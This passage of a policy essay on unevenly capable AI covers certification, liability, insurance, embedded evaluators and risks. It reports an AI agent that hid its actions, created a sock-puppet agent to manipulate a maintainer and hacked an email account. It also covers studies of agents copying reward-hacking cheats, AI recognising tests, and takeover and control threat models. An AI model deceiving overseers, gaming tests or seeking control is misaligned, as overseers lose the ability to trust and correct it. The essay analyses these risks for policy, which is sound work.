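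General models are much harder to certify this way because they do many tasks, and one update can change how well they do all of them. Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, mention one list of 232 work activities and another of about 14,000 skills. At 300 tests for each, enough to confirm a 99% success rate, the shorter list would take about 70,000 tests and the longer one over four million. A few months later, developers would release a new version. Regulators would have to limit certification to tasks where a mistake does serious harm, and automate as much of the testing as they could.

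Developers could publish a jaggedness profile, a chart of how far above or below people a model performs on each of several skills. Morris and colleagues suggest including one in the documents that accompany a new model. They also suggest a version that software can read, so that an agent could pass a task to a model that does it better. Without a profile, people who see a model do one task brilliantly tend to overestimate how well it will do others.

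Morris and colleagues acknowledge that profiles might confuse users, and that a model's own scores may matter less than how it performs with the tools and interface people use. A more serious problem is that a profile contains averages. The 15-puzzle model would have had an excellent average despite its failures on nearly solved boards. A firm can use a profile to choose between two models, but not to determine whether a particular invoice is one of the unusual cases the model gets wrong.

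### Signatures, liability and insurance

Professions handle unusual situations partly by having someone sign the work and answer for it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Anyone can check in minutes whether a case exists, and the threat of a fine gives lawyers a good reason to check.

A signature means much less when the signer has no time to check. If an engineer needs two hours to review a design and agents send her 100 designs a week, reviewing them all would take 200 hours. She will probably sign most of them unread, and her main role will be to take the blame for faults. Professional bodies could prevent this by limiting how many designs one person may sign, or by auditing a random sample and suspending people who missed obvious faults.

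Liability could fall on the company that uses the agent rather than its developer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and it rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Holding the company liable makes sense where it knows more about the task than the developer does. But the developer sees failures across thousands of customers, and only the developer can fix the model.

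One solution would be to make developers liable for mistakes on the tasks they advertise and users liable for mistakes on any others. A developer that claimed its agent could do payroll would pay for payroll mistakes, while a customer who used the same agent to draft a merger agreement would do so at her own risk. This would also make developers' profiles of their agents more accurate, because a developer would have to pay for more mistakes if it overstated its agent's abilities and would lose customers if it understated them.

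Existing law only partly supports this arrangement. A new EU directive, due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, makes developers strictly liable for defective software. It covers injury, damage to property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim. A firm whose AI agent paid the wrong supplier could not claim under the directive and would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

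Insurance can cover that kind of loss. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete on their ability to guarantee results, and some to sell insured outcomes instead of software. Insurers would also have a reason to test agents carefully, since charging the same premium for bookkeeping as for medical advice would lose them money. A small market already exists. The reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began selling cover for AI mistakes through Lloyd's of London. But since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

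Insurers have good reason to be wary of covering AI agents. Suppose 10,000 firms use agents, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the failures are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and almost always between 70 and 130, so premiums of $13,000 per firm would nearly always cover them. If all the firms use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average annual loss is the same, but it arrives as a single $10 billion bill about once a century. Few insurers could pay that. They might limit how many users of any one model they cover, or governments might have to insure the largest losses, as some already do for terrorism and nuclear accidents.

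### Reporting incidents

Insurers and regulators can't price or fix failures they don't hear about. This matters more for uneven AI than for most products, because a weakness no tester thought of may first show up in one company's accounts department. Aviation has a useful precedent. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which publishes the lessons without identifying anyone.

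Existing AI laws mostly concern disasters. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Neither is designed to collect reports of thousands of small failures, such as an agent misreading a particular type of invoice. Firms have little reason to report these voluntarily, since doing so makes them look bad and mainly helps competitors. An insurer could require reports as a condition of cover, which might work better than a law.

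### Evaluators inside AI companies

Certificates and incident reports concern products that people already use. AI companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and outsiders usually can't see what happens. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier, during training or internal use. Its example is an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's own systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot in which METR assessed agents inside four companies.

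On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six to resident bank examiners and says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

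METR's November assessment of Anthropic is a good indication of what such access can achieve. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but this is much weaker assurance than a proof that anyone can download and check.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a more limited program a month later, in which four organizations each look at something different.

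| Organization | What it does at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
| METR | Looks for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | Studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

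OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

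The rules on publication matter as much as access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's work with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz is glad the evaluator program exists but concludes it falls short of Altman's promise, and thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

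Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these evaluators work inside AI companies by invitation. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement, and evaluators who want to stay might soften their conclusions. Legislators could reduce this pressure by requiring the largest developers to admit evaluators chosen by a public body. Slow assessments are another problem, because a company may replace its model before a four-month assessment is finished.

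### Sector rules or licences for models

Most of these instruments regulate uses of AI rather than models. Narayanan and Kapoor favor this approach as part of what they call resilience. Governments would help hospitals, banks and power companies withstand mistakes and attacks, rather than try to keep dangerous AI from spreading.

Jaggedness strengthens the case for regulating AI by sector. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* attributes AI's unevenness to factors such as how easy the results are to check and whether anyone is trying to trick the system. These factors vary between workplaces even if everyone uses the same model. A laboratory can tolerate an agent that strangers could fool but a bank can't, so a single licence for the model would be too strict for the laboratory or too lax for the bank. Sector regulators also know what a dangerous mistake looks like in their field. California could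 bar Waymo from freeways, for example, without deciding whether its cars were safe in general.

Regulating AI sector by sector is difficult because some abilities are dangerous in every sector at once. Morris and colleagues imagine a sudden jump in AI's ability to find flaws in software, which attackers could use against power grids and banks before anyone fixed the flaws. A bank regulator wouldn't see such a model until it was too late, and no sector regulator covers what an AI company does with its own unreleased models.

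Licensing frontier models, as Aguirre proposes, would let a government examine them before release. But a regulator that decides which models to examine by size or average ability could miss a small model with one dangerous skill, since a narrow system like AlphaFold can be superhuman with very little computing power. Licensing could also leave the market to a few large companies that can afford the process. More firms would then depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses, which is what insurers fear. Supporters could answer that licensing can include tests for specific dangerous skills, and that small developers could be exempt unless their models had one.

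A world where AI is superhuman at narrow tasks but unreliable as a general agent should rely mainly on sector rules, since most failures would come from agents attempting ordinary tasks that they do badly. To support those rules, it would also need mandatory early testing for the few skills that are dangerous in any sector, with the results going to the people who run banks and power grids. This could begin as a duty to give notice, which is cheaper than a licence and easier to get through a legislature. The case for requiring a licence becomes much stronger if AI gains those skills faster than banks and power companies can prepare.

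## Which dangers such a world would have

If agents are too unreliable to run a finance department alone, they are probably too unreliable to take over a country alone. This is the main reason to think such a world would be safer than one with dependable general agents. But their unreliability offers no protection against people who misuse AI's best skills, or against accidents.

### Whether uneven AI is safer

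Morris and colleagues think a very jagged system is "arguably" less likely to escape human control than an evenly capable one. Such a system may be a specialist that can't carry out a complex plan across several fields, so it keeps depending on people to do the parts it can't. Those people can refuse, or notice what the system is doing. Morris and colleagues call for experiments to test this idea.

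They also describe an opposite danger, which they call the "Golem Problem" after the clay giant of Jewish folklore. It arises when a system has superhuman power in one area but too little common sense to use it safely. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to free up storage space, and the agent decides to delete old scans that doctors still need. The hospital's access controls would stop a mediocre programmer, but an agent that is superhuman at finding software flaws might get around them and delete the scans.

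Both claims can be true, because the first is about an AI carrying out a long plan of its own, while an accident may take only one bad action.

Unreliability matters less when an attacker can keep trying. A program that breaks into only 1% of the servers it attacks has a 95% chance of getting into at least one of 300, if the attempts are independent, even though an employee with the same success rate would be useless. An AI trying to seize power would benefit less from repeated attempts, because its early failures would alert people.

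### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and anyone who wants to stop them is as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

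A week later, Christiano gave figures in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go full speed ahead. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano had changed his mind partly because AI had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and partly because of METR's findings about Anthropic.

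*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports an expert's view that an AI could recruit human allies, turn people with conflicting goals against one another, and confuse the public about who was responsible for a crisis. This would require broad skills, and the expert assumes that AI may soon be much better than people at almost everything. Morris and colleagues' reassuring argument applies only until that happens. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the expert's figures imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence would lead to one within the year. Superintelligence wouldn't exist in a world where AI is superhuman only at narrow tasks, so most of the risk he describes would be absent until that world ended.

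Experts disagree somewhat about this premise. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, is more doubtful that AI will soon transform most professions. He compares training AI to training a robot in simulation, which works well for walking but much less well for many other tasks. Christiano thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data center could have the skills to escape human control.

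One of Christiano's examples doesn't depend on superintelligence. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts how a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, during a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. When a person stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the software and argued for accepting the code. The first agent also hacked the software maintainer's email account. Christiano links such behavior to training that rewards high scores instead of actual help.

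This was a single incident, and the agent was very far from controlling a government. But it combined hacking with manipulating a person, which a purely specialized AI couldn't do. Apparently, an agent can have a wide enough range of skills to deceive people well before it can do their jobs reliably.

### Misuse of AI's strongest skills

People who want to misuse AI don't need a reliable agent if they can do the planning themselves. This danger seemed to have arrived in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP that let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites.

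The people who found the flaws were trying to fix them. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found one in August while auditing PHP's code with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Wiz team later found the flaws independently, using models from both companies. Calif used only publicly available models and no special tools, and said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

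*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed several worrying PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. Once Calif had working attacks, the finders and PHP's maintainers spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them publicly on October 21. Word leaked early, and British and EU cybersecurity agencies advised organizations to take systems offline.

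The mass attack that many people expected didn't come. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of widespread exploitation as of October 26. One researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but on decoy servers that he had deliberately made easy to attack. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted about 209,000 attempts on the company's sensors by October 28 and confirmed that two had succeeded, or about one in 100,000. Experts interviewed for Greig's *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (2026) said that most of the attack programs in circulation worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

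More skilled attackers did better. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who used AI to help build the attack. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) counts 24 firewalls instead of 25 servers. In late November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

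It probably hadn't. The flaws were hard to exploit, and defenders had a head start of about two months. Whittaker thinks the secrecy helped but that everyone also got lucky. The security firm Trail of Bits had built an attack that its chief executive said worked against ordinary servers, and kept it private. In the violent ending of the Plateau scenario, criminals use reliable agents that anyone can download, but releasing the Trail of Bits attack might have done a lot of damage without such agents.

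Developers can try to leave dangerous skills out of their models. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Presumably much of the skill needed to attack software comes from learning to write it.

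The filtering did some good, since the model now failed about twice as many of the test's tasks. But Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone with enough computing power can now try to train the missing material back in, and Moonshot can't recall the copies.

### Trusting AI too much

Morris and colleagues warn that users impressed by an AI's best work may stop checking the rest. They suggest that a model could refuse tasks it does badly, recommend a better model, or attach a warning. This would help only with weaknesses the model can detect, and Fable 5.2 didn't detect the lapses of taste that Mollick found.

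Over-reliance on AI in war could kill civilians. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In the same war, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by November 26.

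Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike, if any. He also said that a human makes the final decision.

AI's part in the deaths therefore remains disputed. Palantir's denial and the officials' accounts could both be right, because software can work as designed on outdated information. In that case, the failure would be that people trusted the result without asking how old the information was.

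A human decision is a safeguard only if the person has time to disagree. At a thousand targets in 24 hours, a single team working around the clock would have had about 86 seconds per target, hardly enough to check anything, while 100 such teams would have had nearly two and a half hours. If a targeting system were right 99% of the time, to take a hypothetical figure, ten of its thousand targets would still be wrong, and its record of accuracy would make people less inclined to look for them.

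### Failures that spread between agents

Companies increasingly use teams of agents that read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether bad habits spread in such teams.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The only way to pass it was to cheat, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected.

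| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty file, in a team's first round | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The high cheating rate in the first round came from one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in a team whose instructions didn't include it.

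The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who plans to have AI check AI. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the file, where other agents could see how they worked, and a third of those agents cheated too.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network was a planted cheater, and nothing was marked as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from planted honest agents kept the final share to 12%.

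These results suggest that a firm may not make unreliable agents safe by using several at once. If four agents each cheated independently on 7% of tasks, all four would cheat on the same task about once in 40,000 tasks. But if one agent cheats and the other three see that the cheat was accepted, and each has a 94% chance of copying it, there is an 83% chance that all three will.

The experiments have important limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mixing models might therefore slow the spread of cheating, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far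 more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A firm can also act on the causes by removing rejected work from the shared file and having agents warn one another about faulty tests. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and a second warning reduced it to two.

### Why protection may lag behind attack

It is usually easy to tell whether an attack has worked, for example whether a program got into a server or a drone hit its target. Developers can train AI on tasks like these with automatic checkers, so attack skills are likely to be among AI's strongest.

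Much protective work is harder to score. A safety researcher wants to know how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested. Even a good test result may mean little, because AI systems can recognize a test and adjust their behavior, as Christiano pointed out in Toronto. A government that adopts a new AI policy may wait years to learn whether the policy was wise, and will never see what would have happened without it. When models designed evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful, which is an early example of AI's safety work lagging behind its coding.

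This lag is a particular problem for plans that rely on AI to make AI safe. Christiano doubts that any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution. In a world with such uneven capabilities, AI might be superhuman at breaking into computers for years while remaining mediocre at safety research.

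But some protective work is easy to check. The search for flaws in PHP used the same skill as an attack would, and a computer can verify a proof that a program has some security property. The delay in cybersecurity comes mostly from people. Suppose criminals need 60 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, and a small firm takes 30 days to install the fix. The firm is safe, but if AI cuts the 60 days to two, it is exposed for 28 days even though defenders found the flaw first. Alspach (2026) notes in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that how quickly an organization can respond may depend heavily on its size.

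In a passage she added to *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* after giving the talk, Toner recommends pushing protective uses of AI now, naming automated safety research, biodefense and cyberdefense. If AI improves unevenly, it could stay bad at these tasks, so people should try to make it good at them rather than wait for better systems, as might make sense if AI improved evenly.

Next year's models may do this year's defensive work better and more cheaply, which is a good reason not to spend everything at once on running today's models. It is a weaker reason to delay paying maintainers of important software or collecting expert judgments of safety research, which take time however good the models are. Whittaker reports that PHP gets more and more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized access to its cybersecurity program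 for defenders who lack resources, but those defenders will also need people to install the fixes.

Another objection is that better tools for finding flaws help attackers too. Defenders can reduce this problem by getting the tools first, as they did with PHP, and by focusing on work that is of little use to attackers, such as installing fixes faster.

Toner also thinks that a long period of people and AI working together would favor "AI control", in which people use some AI systems to monitor and restrict others they don't trust. Vaid's reviewer caught all but one of the cheats, which is encouraging evidence for this. But the monitor would also have to keep what it caught away from the other agents.

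### Which dangers grow with time

Some of these dangers should shrink if AI capabilities stay this uneven for long. Old software has a limited number of flaws, and defenders with good AI can keep removing them, if the fixes reach people and new code doesn't add flaws faster. Users will probably learn where a particular system is weak, but that knowledge goes out of date with each new model, and people who have relied on AI for years may have lost the skill to notice its mistakes.

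Failures that many agents share will probably become more dangerous. As agents take over more work, more of them will run on the same few models and read one another's output. A recurring error that now spoils some code could then affect payments or medical records at thousands of firms.

A takeover is unlikely while agents are unreliable. A long delay before they become reliable would give people time to work on safety, but the agents would then have far stronger hacking skills to draw on than they would today. Morris and colleagues recommend tracking AI's general level of ability as well as its strongest skills, because complex attacks combine several skills. A regulator who tracked only hacking scores could miss an improvement in planning that made those hacking skills much more dangerous.

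The danger most likely to build up over decades is the power of whoever owns the best narrow systems. Suppose a government's AI finds ten new flaws a month in other countries' software, and those countries fix eight of them. Its stock of usable flaws grows by two a month, to 240 after ten years. The government doesn't need a general agent to benefit, because its officials can decide when to use the flaws. The owner of the best system for designing weapons or trading shares could build up a similar advantage.

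Such an owner would still need people to do what AI can't, and those people could refuse or tell the press. The same dependence makes a jagged AI less likely to seize power by itself. But this dependence protects the public less as the number of people an owner needs falls from thousands to a few dozen, whom the owner can choose for their loyalty.

Rivals can catch up. Moonshot made its model's hacking skills available to everyone within two weeks of releasing the model. Christiano says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so theft could have a similar effect. But every copy that weakens the leading owner's position also gives another group the means to attack. As long as AI's most dangerous skills exceed people's ability to defend against them, governments will have to choose between letting a few owners keep those skills and letting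 many people have them.
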